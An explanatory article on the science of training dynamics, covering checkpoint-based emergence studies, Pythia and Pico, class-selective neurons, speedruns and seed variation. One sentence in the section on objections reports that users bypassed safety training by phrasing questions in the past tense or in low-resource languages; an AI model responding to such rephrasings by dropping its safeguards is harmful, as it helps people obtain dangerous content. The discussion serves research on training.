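# Studying how mechanisms emerge while a neural network is trained

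## What a study of emergence asks, and how it differs from training for performance

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and changing the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This is done many thousands of times. Engineers choose the training procedure, the architecture and the data, but they don't write the computations that the finished network carries out, which form during training. An emergence study follows a network through training to explain how one of these computations, or the behaviour it produces, came to exist. Most training is instead training for performance, which aims to produce the best final model for a given budget, as measured by error rates or benchmark scores.

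### What training changes inside a model

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a small language model should give a high probability to "are" and a low one to "is". Its loss on this example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "are", the loss is 1.39 at a probability of 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0 at 1.

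Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and moves each one a short distance in that direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one step as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, z for the training example, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the slope of the loss along each parameter) and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. In practice a step averages over a batch of many examples. These examples are the training data. Test data are examples that never enter an update, so a score on them shows whether the model copes with sentences it has not met.

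A model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a sentence, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, differ from sentence to sentence. Most current language models are transformers, which hold a list of activations at each position in the text and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. In the example, a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", where the model must predict the verb.

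The fact that the subject is plural is a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as a component that marks "keys" as a plural subject, the head that carries the mark forward, and an MLP that raises the score of plural verbs. "Mechanism" is a looser word for whatever internal computation produces a behaviour, whether or not anyone has mapped the full circuit.

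To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means removing or replacing its output. If ablating an attention head makes the model switch from "are" to "is" after a plural subject, subject-verb agreement depended on that head. This result applies only to the model at that point in training. To test other points, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at particular steps. They can then run the same sentence through the model at steps 1,000 and 100,000 and ablate the same head at both checkpoints.

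### Two meanings of "emergence"

In much of the writing on language models, "emergence" refers to abilities that appear as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Each score comes from a separate model, so the results don't show when the 13-billion-parameter model became able to do arithmetic during its training.

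The other meaning of emergence is the appearance of something during one training run, and this is the meaning that matters for an emergence study. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines the point of emergence as the earliest training step at which the model's most probable next token is the correct one. The paper applies this definition to Pythia, a suite of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released in *Pythia* (2023) with 154 checkpoints per model. For each model size, it compares ten runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. The same ability emerged at different points in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models.

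So the two meanings are related, since a bigger model may gain the same ability earlier in training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) supports this. It plots the benchmark scores of intermediate checkpoints from models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters against their loss on general text, and the scores start to rise at about the same loss whatever the model's size. This is slightly at odds with the results from the ten seeds, because runs that differ only in seed usually have very similar loss curves. The results may differ because this paper measures scores on whole benchmarks, while the other measures whether a single token is correct.

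Some definitions of emergence require more than a jump in a score. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) defines it along any axis (data, compute or parameters), but also requires the model to have learned some structure that improves several tasks together. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adopts a stricter criterion from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which the best evidence that an ability is emergent is a compact internal mechanism that explains it. According to the survey, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against this criterion. Testing them requires examining the models' internals, which benchmark curves do not show.

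### One run, two aims

Suppose the small language model trains for 100,000 steps, and every 1,000 steps researchers test whether it picks the right verb. In half of the test sentences, the noun just before the verb matches the subject in number ("The keys to the cabinets"), and in the other half it differs ("The keys to the cabinet"). The model's accuracy stays at 50 per cent until step 60,000, then rises to 95 per cent by step 65,000.

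Someone training for performance sees the plateau as 60,000 steps of wasted computing. They might raise the learning rate, add more of the difficult sentences, or try another architecture. If the jump then comes at step 20,000, they have solved their problem, whether or not anyone can explain why it came earlier. They keep the saved checkpoint with the best test score.

Someone studying emergence also wants the other checkpoints, to find out what was changing while the score was flat. A model that guesses at random gets half of these sentences right, and so does one that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. The score could therefore stay at 50 per cent while the model went from having no rule to having the wrong one. Scoring the sentences that the nearest-noun rule gets right separately from those it gets wrong would reveal this change, because accuracy would climb towards 100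 per cent on the first group and fall towards zero on the second. The head that links "cabinet" back to "keys" might also have begun to form at step 30,000 but still have been too weak to outweigh the nearest-noun rule. Scores do sometimes stay flat and then jump. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training itself should be an object of science. They contrast two responses to a model that misbehaves. One is to ask what further training would remove the behaviour, and the other is to ask why the model developed it and how that could have been avoided. They point out that answering the first question doesn't necessarily answer the second, because researchers could find a recipe that works by searching enough configurations, without learning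 why it works.

None of this requires separate runs. Saving a checkpoint takes storage and time but doesn't change the parameters. Keeping runs comparable, however, can reduce performance. The Pythia team trained all its models on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size. It also used one layer design throughout, although the usual advice was against it for models under 6 billion parameters. The team expected the smaller models to perform worse as a result, but was surprised to find that the suite matched OPT, Meta's family of models, at equal sizes. The evidence from Pico, a toolkit for training small models and recording what happens inside them, is more mixed. *Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) describes its models as comparable to Pythia and OPT, but the largest, at 570 million parameters, scores below the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on all four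 benchmarks reported. It was also trained on about a sixth less text, so the gap is not a clean measure of how designing a run for study affects performance.

### The questions, and what would answer them

A researcher studying the agreement mechanism would naturally ask when it formed. Testing each checkpoint shows when the behaviour appeared, but the mechanism may have formed earlier, so she also needs to measure the mechanism itself, for example by how strongly the head attends from "cabinet" to "keys" or how far the score drops when she ablates the head. She can date the mechanism only to within the gap between checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints are closer together at the very beginning of training, and after that they are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart.

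Once researchers have dated several mechanisms, they know the order in which they appeared and may suspect that the later ones grew out of the earlier ones. Dates alone cannot confirm this, but researchers can get stronger evidence by blocking the earlier structure and checking whether the later one forms late or not at all. Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanked-out words. Attention heads that follow syntactic relations appeared first, and grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. Barez and colleagues recount that when the researchers suppressed the attention structure, the grammatical ability developed late.

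Researchers who study emergence ask whether a mechanism formed gradually or suddenly. To find out, they need closely spaced measurements of both the behaviour and the individual components, because one can change gradually while the other changes suddenly. Singh and colleagues (2024) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In their controlled setting, many heads took on this behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the total.

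Researchers can easily forget to check whether a mechanism persists, because this means continuing to measure after it has emerged. In small models trained on synthetic sequences, Singh and colleagues (2023) saw in-context learning (making better predictions by using information earlier in the same text) arise and then give way to answers stored in the parameters, while the training loss was still falling. Anyone who examined only the last checkpoint could have missed that in-context learning had ever appeared. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which an ability lasts while the components that carry it out change, so researchers have to track both the ability and the components.

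Testing whether a finding recurs requires repeated training runs that change only the seed or the model size. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that earlier work found language models acquire skills along broadly similar paths across seeds, model families and mixtures of training data. This is compatible with the scattered times seen in the ten Pythia runs, because skills can emerge in the same order even if the time at which each one emerges changes. Such repeated runs are seldom possible to study for large models. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, says in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely give access to intermediate checkpoints, and even more rarely to a second run.

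To find a cause in the data or the settings, researchers change one factor and keep the rest fixed. In a forked run, they continue training from the same checkpoint two or more times, with a single difference between the continuations. The Pythia team retrained the last 7 per cent of a run, and in another version the last 21 per cent, after changing most pronouns in the data to feminine ones. The resulting models scored lower on a benchmark of gender bias. Other experiments change the data from the first step. According to the survey, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning appeared in their models only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare.

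The last question is whether anyone could have predicted the mechanism, and only a forecast made before the outcome can settle it. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding behavioural ones are retrospective, because researchers took apart the finished mechanism first and then went back through the checkpoints to watch it form. In the imagined run, once somebody has found the agreement head at step 100,000, it is not hard to see it growing at step 30,000, but it is harder to pick it out from all the other heads at step 30,000 without knowing what it will become.

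### Who does this work, and under which names

Researchers publish this work under several overlapping labels. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the broad label "training dynamics" for studies that follow a model's performance, parameters and activations across training steps, including some that compare the changes with human brain activity. The Pico team at the University of Cambridge prefers "learning dynamics", which means much the same.

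"Developmental interpretability" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is a programme that Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023 to look for distinct stages in training, drawing on a mathematical theory of learning. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, uses the term for the whole field and contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. Mechanistic researchers study how a model computes its output, while developmental researchers study how the learned algorithms came about and changed. Saphra makes nearly the same distinction when she says that most of her colleagues ask how a model works while she asks why it works that way.

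Barez and colleagues add the term "interpretability across time" for work meant to predict and steer training as well as describe it. They include the Pythia suite, which came largely from the research group EleutherAI, in this category. The circle of researchers is small, and Barez, Biderman and Saphra co-wrote both the 2026 survey and the 2026 position paper, so much of the current description of the field comes from people who are arguing for it.

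## Whether a finished model can be explained without its history

Most researchers who look inside neural networks examine only the last checkpoint. Saphra thinks this makes it hard to tell an explanation from a pleasing story. She made the argument in two paragraphs of her doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), and expanded it in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. "Creationism" is her word for interpreting a model as if it had appeared in its final state.

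### The argument from evolution

Saphra begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought the nesting bird was a gracious host who fed the cuckoo chick even more eagerly than her own. Darwin's work on brood parasites suggested that she was being tricked. Both explanations fit the feeding that an observer sees, so choosing between them requires knowing the history of the behaviour.

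A structure in a trained network could have any of several histories. It might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having served a function early in training that it no longer serves. It might depend on a structure that formed before it. It might have weakened because a competing structure took over its function, or it might be a side effect of training that never had a function. A researcher with only the final checkpoint will have trouble telling these histories apart.

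Saphra's main example is that in some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's syntax tree also have similar representations, which looks like evidence that the models group words by syntax. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", the words "football" and "match" are close in the tree and also occur together much more often than "uncle" and "football" do, which alone might explain the similarity. The training history makes the grammatical reading more credible for some models, because they learn short-range relations first and learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from familiar phrases. Saphra had found this in her thesis with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, using synthetic data.

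She also describes nearly making the mistake herself. Her team had trained text classifiers with different seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The team suspected that the runs were trapped in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them). But the clusters would have looked the same if some runs were just slower and would later have joined the others. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, so runs could get stuck, although some did cross to the better cluster.

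Researchers who study finished models can reply that they also run experiments, in which they ablate components and measure the damage. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that switching off a neuron may damage performance because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model, not because it does the job the researcher has in mind. Training provides a further check, since a structure responsible for a function should arise at the same time as that function. But she doesn't think observing training is enough either. She writes in her Gradient essay that causal claims require interventions, and that some claims need no history, such as that hearts pump blood or that a certain neuron responds to a certain property.

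### The case of class-selective neurons

The best worked-out example comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. These neurons were attractive to researchers because each seemed to come with a label saying what it was for. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured the property with an index:

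SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its average for all other classes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores about 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

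Earlier researchers had mostly tested these selective neurons by ablating them in trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos saw two problems with ablation. Several neurons may carry the same information, so removing one does little even if the information matters. Ablation also removes a neuron from a network that has already learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons.

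They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average SI)

With a negative α, selectivity raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces selectivity, while a positive α has the opposite effect. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. In ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below it with further cuts. ResNet20, trained on a simpler dataset, gained no accuracy from lower selectivity, but removing nearly all its selectivity lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. VGG16 lost about half a point when selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks.

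So the networks mostly didn't need the selectivity they had learned, and in one of the three it reduced performance. Later accounts make stronger claims. Biderman and colleagues say in their position paper that selective neurons turned out to damage performance, and Saphra told Quanta that performance improves without them. Both statements fit the result for ResNet18 but not for the other two networks.

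If networks don't need selective neurons, why do they learn them? *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracks selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, over 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell and settled at a lower level in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

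They then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the early and intermediate layers, this did more harm in the first epochs than later, although the trend was weak in one of the three groups of layers. Ablating neurons at random did even more harm at every epoch. The selective neurons in these layers were therefore more important early in training than late, but they were never the most important ones. In the last group of layers, which produces the class, selective neurons remained important throughout training.

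The final experiment applied the penalty from Leavitt and Morcos only to the early and intermediate layers, at a strength of α = −20. Networks penalized from the start did clearly worse than networks trained without the penalty. Those penalized from epoch 1 or epoch 5 onward did almost as well, which places the sensitive period in the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selectivity left in these layers is a vestige of something the network needed early in training.

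Early selectivity may not be strictly needed. When the team lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network had caught up by epoch 20, so early suppression delayed learning but did not prevent it. A mild penalty of α = −1 made little difference even from the start. A strong penalty may disrupt the first epoch for reasons unrelated to selectivity, since increasing selectivity in the early epochs was also harmful. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that early layers supply a crude shortcut, which later layers pick up while the network is still close to linear. They found that early and late layers have similar representations at this stage, but they leave open how selectivity helps.

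### How it works now and how it arose

This case also supports an objection to Saphra. Several researchers had ablated selective neurons in finished networks, found that accuracy barely fell, and concluded that the neurons contributed little. They were right about the early and intermediate layers, and they didn't need checkpoints to find out. The training experiments instead showed whether the network had to learn these neurons and why it did.

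Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar distinction for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, regardless of the part's origin. William Harvey could say that the heart pumps blood more than two centuries before Darwin, which is a difficulty for the view that functions depend on natural selection. A trait's origin can even mislead people about what it does now. Feathers may have spread first through mating displays, then because they helped with warmth, and only later because they helped with flight, so their origin would not explain what they do on a wing. Some philosophers accept both notions of function because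 they answer different questions.

Ablating an attention head at the last checkpoint is the right way to find out what depends on it now, and training history can't replace that test. But calling a structure "vestigial" means that it once did something and has stopped, which is a claim about the past as well as the present. Researchers who find an idle neuron in a finished model can't tell from that model alone whether it is a leftover from earlier in training.

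*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) divides the questions more finely, using a scheme that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed in 1963 for animal behaviour. For AI, the four questions are what internal mechanism causes a behaviour, how training and data produced it, what purpose it serves, and what incentives shaped the kinds of model people build. In this scheme, a training run corresponds to development and the history of the field to evolution. Saphra's analogy is therefore loose, and she says that gradient descent is not literally evolution.

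Researchers need a model's training history to find out whether a structure appeared before the behaviour it supposedly produces, or whether the model once used a method it later dropped, as in the temporary copying phase in name prediction. They still have to intervene to find causes, as Ranadive and colleagues did.

### Three tests of understanding

Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs that researchers understand training, because it is easy to give a convincing explanation of a run that has already finished. The first is to predict a property of a model before its run ends, and ideally before it starts. The second is to notice that a run is heading towards an undesirable result and redirect it. The third, and hardest, is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

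AI companies can predict a model's final loss fairly well from its size and computing budget, but attempts to forecast or redirect other properties have had more mixed results. Developers are even further from being able to design a model's properties. For example, training an image generator on images that show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics report doesn't make its output match those proportions, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method does.

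They call these abilities necessary but not sufficient for understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it. By this standard, the selective-neuron work does reasonably well for a retrospective study. Before testing, Ranadive and colleagues hypothesised that suppression would do more harm from epoch 0 than from epoch 5, but nobody had forecast the early spike in selectivity.

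### Objections to a science of training

Experiments at large scale, benchmarks and repairs after training keep producing better systems, so many engineers would say that studying the training process is unnecessary. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach works, but argue that such repairs are fragile and don't remove the cause of the problem. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The images became more varied, but the model was as biased as before. This is a fair criticism of the repair, but it doesn't show that studying training would have produced a better one. Biderman and colleagues say that research on fairness has barely begun to use training experiments.

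Some safety researchers add that companies are deploying models now, so reducing harm can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that stopgaps are often necessary, but reply that they keep failing, since users have got past safety training by putting a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They want to study training alongside these measures, so the two sides mostly disagree about how to divide effort.

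Another view is that AI systems could do the research themselves and find what works, whether or not any human understands it. Biderman and colleagues argue that this view confuses optimisation with understanding, and that such research would produce models faster without making their failures easier to foresee. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) answer a related worry, that AI will understand itself before people do. They expect breakthroughs to come from human experts working with AI, though this forecast could prove wrong. They also argue, independently of that forecast, that people need a theory they can read if they are to oversee AI systems. Automated researchers could study checkpoints too, so the first view is an objection to the need for human understanding rather than to the value of a model's training history.

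The last objection is that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any useful theory. Biderman and colleagues point out that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to describe random processes well. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, treat the complexity as a reason to study learning. They note that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that plays Go or recognises objects has absorbed so much detail from its data that its millions of parameters may have no short description, but the code that trains it fits on a few pages and people understand it.

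This view may be too pessimistic about finished networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, suggests that more compact descriptions of them may exist, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may find one. Their argument also supports studying the training recipe more than the training history. But someone could understand every line of the code that trains a ResNet-50 and still not know that selectivity would peak in the first epoch.

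Simon and colleagues want to close this gap with "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that makes testable predictions. Researchers can record every parameter and gradient during training, so they see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information. They don't expect to explain large language models soon, but they point to partial results that are already useful, such as rules for choosing a large model's learning rate from experiments on small ones.

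Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers, they say, have mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, so much remains to be explained about how and why those mechanisms form. Theorists could help by working out when training produces the structures that interpretability researchers tend to assume, such as features that correspond to directions in the activations, or circuits confined to a few components. Interpretability researchers, in turn, keep finding specific mechanisms for theorists to explain. Simon and colleagues echo Saphra in hoping that their theory will do for networks what evolution did for biology. They also concede that it would be too low-level to show on its own what a feature means, so researchers would still have to examine the model to learn that a certain direction represents a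 plural subject.

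## Building a training run to be observed

Many popular training tools don't record activations or gradients unless the user adds code for it, and recovering an unsaved checkpoint requires repeating the training. So researchers have to choose what to record before a run begins, often before they know which mechanism they will want to study.

### What training and analysis tools record

Engineers train the largest models with software such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which spread the work over many processors. Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that neither has a built-in way to inspect a model's intermediate states. SmolLM and nanoGPT offer short, readable training loops that are easy to modify, but users have to write their own code to monitor activations or gradients. Analysis libraries such as TransformerLens can examine activations in detail, but they start from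 a saved checkpoint.

A team can still use a fast training platform to study how mechanisms emerge. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with two efficient libraries, DeepSpeed and GPT-NeoX, and saved many more checkpoints than usual.

Pico has one library for training and another for analysis. The training library saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps by default. Each checkpoint holds the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into updates), and the activations and gradients of three parts of every layer, two in attention and one in the MLP. It also holds the batch of text that produced those activations. Users can also record activations on a fixed batch, so that differences between checkpoints come from changes in the model and not from changes in the text. The analysis library uses these records to compute measurements, such as how similar a layer's activations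 are at two checkpoints.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compare Pico with six other tools:

| Tool | Custom training | Checkpoints | Recording of activations and gradients | Analysis tools | Suits a low budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pico | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| TransformerLens | None | None | Full | Full | Full |
| ACDC | None | None | Full | Full | Full |
| SAELens | None | None | Partial | Full | Full |
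| SmolLM2 | Full | Partial | None | None | Full |
| Pythia | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Full |
| OLMo | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial |

(ACDC searches for circuits automatically, SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, and OLMo is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, or AI2.)

Pico's makers chose these columns, and Pico is the only tool with full marks in all of them. A column for model size or repeated runs would have favoured Pythia, which goes up to 12 billion parameters and has ten seeds at some sizes.

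### What Pico's records show, and what they cost

The Pico team describes two case studies. In the first, they added MAML, a method that alternates short bursts of learning on one task with an update meant to help the model adapt to many tasks. This lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 4 to 15 per cent. Unlike the final score, the training records showed that the loss jumped at certain points, and that the weights and gradients became concentrated in fewer dimensions at the same points. The team suggests that MAML repeatedly compresses the model's learning into a few directions and then lets it spread out again.

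The second case study used ReLoRA, which aims to make training more efficient by restricting updates to a small number of directions. The model did worse than an ordinary one on BLiMP, a test of grammar. To find out why, the team looked at the gradients' condition number, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which a matrix stretches its inputs. High values tend to make training numerically unstable. ReLoRA's gradients had much higher values than the ordinary model's, and they varied widely between layers.

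In both cases the records suggested an explanation that nobody could have drawn from the final score, but neither has been tested yet. The team proposes follow-up experiments, such as changing how often ReLoRA resets its updates, to test whether the unstable gradients cause the poor grammar or merely accompany it.

Pico's four models have 11, 65, 181 and 570 million parameters. Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained each for 125,000 steps, or 250 billion tokens, on 16 A100 GPUs. The smallest took 4,926 GPU-hours, and the largest, with about fifty times as many parameters, took 7,465. Overheads therefore probably took up much of the smallest model's time. One was streaming the training data over the network, which made loading each batch 80 to 100 per cent slower. The team cites 4,830 GPU-hours for the Pythia model with a billion parameters, but warns that differences in hardware and software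 make such comparisons unreliable.

Each checkpoint of the 570-million-parameter model takes 7.5 GB for the model's state and another 2 GB for the activations and gradients. At the default spacing, a full run would fill about 1.2 terabytes. The 11-million-parameter model needs less than 0.2 GB per checkpoint, or about 24 GB for the run.

### What a speedrun keeps

A training speedrun has nearly the opposite aim. In the best-known one, contestants train a language model to a fixed loss on unseen text as fast as they can on eight H100 processors. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 in the contest's smaller category, which started from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Over that period, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

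Every record in the contest comes with its code changes and a description of the idea. The contest doesn't keep failed attempts, which, as METR points out, makes the successful ideas hard to interpret. Contestants also don't need any checkpoints from the middle of the run. The documentation for nanochat, a related project with its own speedrun, tells users to monitor the loss and the final benchmark score. Its command for quick experiments, as given on Mintlify, sets the saving interval to −1, which appears to switch off intermediate checkpoints.

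This makes sense if the aim is a cheaper model. OpenAI's original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, according to a post by nanochat's creator, Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy had beaten GPT-2's benchmark score in about three hours for $73. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks to reduce the number of steps needed to reach a target loss. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as Pico's largest model, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents compared their runs by a single number, but an emergence study might use the same amount of computing to take thousands of different measurements of one run.

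Even with checkpoints, a speedrun would be awkward to study, because many of its tricks change the training conditions partway through. METR lists a batch size that rises in three phases and a period of training on shorter texts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also describes an attention window that widens during training and a learning rate that falls towards the end. If an attention head starts to attend to more distant tokens just after the window widens, the wider window may be the whole explanation.

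Looking only at the time and the final loss can also hide mistakes. METR reports that an AI system working on the speedrun discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring the window size setting. The contestants had missed this for months while they kept breaking records.

### How far apart to save checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of the Pythia model. They saved the first at step 0, before training began, then others at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then one at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

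Storage is one reason not to save every step. At 4 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 160-million-parameter model take 0.64 GB, so 154 checkpoints take about 99 GB. Saving all 143,000 steps would take about 92 TB. Adam, the optimiser that Pythia used, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Resuming training exactly from any checkpoint requires saving those too, which roughly triples the storage.

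Pythia's checkpoints can still be too far apart. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 come at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. If a mechanism forms between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, roughly when induction heads appear in many models, only the step 2,000 checkpoint falls in that window. It could show the mechanism half-formed, but not whether it grew steadily or appeared within 50 steps. Saving every hundredth step would put 12 checkpoints in the window, which would take less than 8 GB in total for the 160-million-parameter model.

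It is hard to know where to put checkpoints, so researchers may need one run to find the interesting period and another to record it closely. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* when 1,000-step gaps proved too coarse for their question.

The timing of the first published checkpoint also matters. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters. The earliest checkpoint it uses for the Pythia model came after about 2 million tokens. The earliest published for AI2's OLMo came after 2 billion, and for its relative OLMoE after 20 billion. OLMoE's first checkpoint already had induction heads, so Xu's figure of 20 billion tokens for their appearance is only an upper bound.

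Xu also reports a sharp transition in OLMo, where the share of attention heads that mostly attend to the first token of the text rose from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints in his sample. Those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so although the change was faster than the one he saw in Pythia, it could have taken tens of thousands of steps.

AI2 has since published earlier checkpoints. Those listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) begin at step 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and at step 0 for OLMo 3. The step 0 checkpoint is the untrained model, which is a useful baseline because some measurements give a positive result even on random weights.

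### Knowing what the model read

If a behaviour appears between steps 60,000 and 61,000, researchers may want to check whether something in those thousand batches caused it. The Pythia team supplies a tool that reconstructs the exact batch at every step. According to *OLMo* (2024), AI2 made the same possible for its first models and shuffled the data into the same order for each run.

Biderman and colleagues used their records to test whether a passage's position in training affected how likely Pythia was to memorise it, and found that it did not. They also compared the models' accuracy at each checkpoint with how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data up to that point. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy and frequency became correlated after about 65,000 steps. The correlation was largely absent earlier and in smaller models.

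If a small and a large Pythia model diverge at step 20,000, different text can't be the reason, because both were trained on the same batches in the same order. But this shared order also means that an accident of the shuffling, such as a cluster of computer code at step 20,000, would affect every model in the suite, and researchers could mistake its effect for a general fact about training.

### Repeating the run with other seeds

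Repeated runs with different data orders and starting parameters can expose such accidents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. There are now 50 runs across these sizes, including the originals, and the new runs provide about 7,000 more checkpoints.

A new seed in this collection changes both the starting parameters and how documents are shuffled and packed into batches, so if two runs differ, researchers can't tell which change was responsible. A collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes extra runs of the 160-million-parameter model in which only the starting parameters differ.

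For most model sizes and seeds, average accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 and then followed much the same path. But runs with similar scores often got different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models give identical answers and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On two multiple-choice tests, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the early agreement arose because every model began with the same wrong answers. An emergence study that tracks only average accuracy would miss both the early agreement and the later divergence.

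They also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The resulting curves were very similar across model sizes, with average correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. This supports using small models as a guide to larger ones, at least up to 410 million parameters. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail.

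Two of the 50 runs, both training models with 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues computed summary statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, then fitted a statistical model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two failing runs began to depart from this order long before their accuracy fell. They entered one state too early, never made the usual next transition, and later returned to an earlier state.

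So far, that apparent early warning works only in hindsight. The researchers needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy. With the full run, the states explained 99 per cent of the variation in final accuracy among the 410-million-parameter runs but only 3 per cent among the 160-million-parameter runs, none of which had failed. So the method seems mainly to detect failures, and it has been tested on only two.

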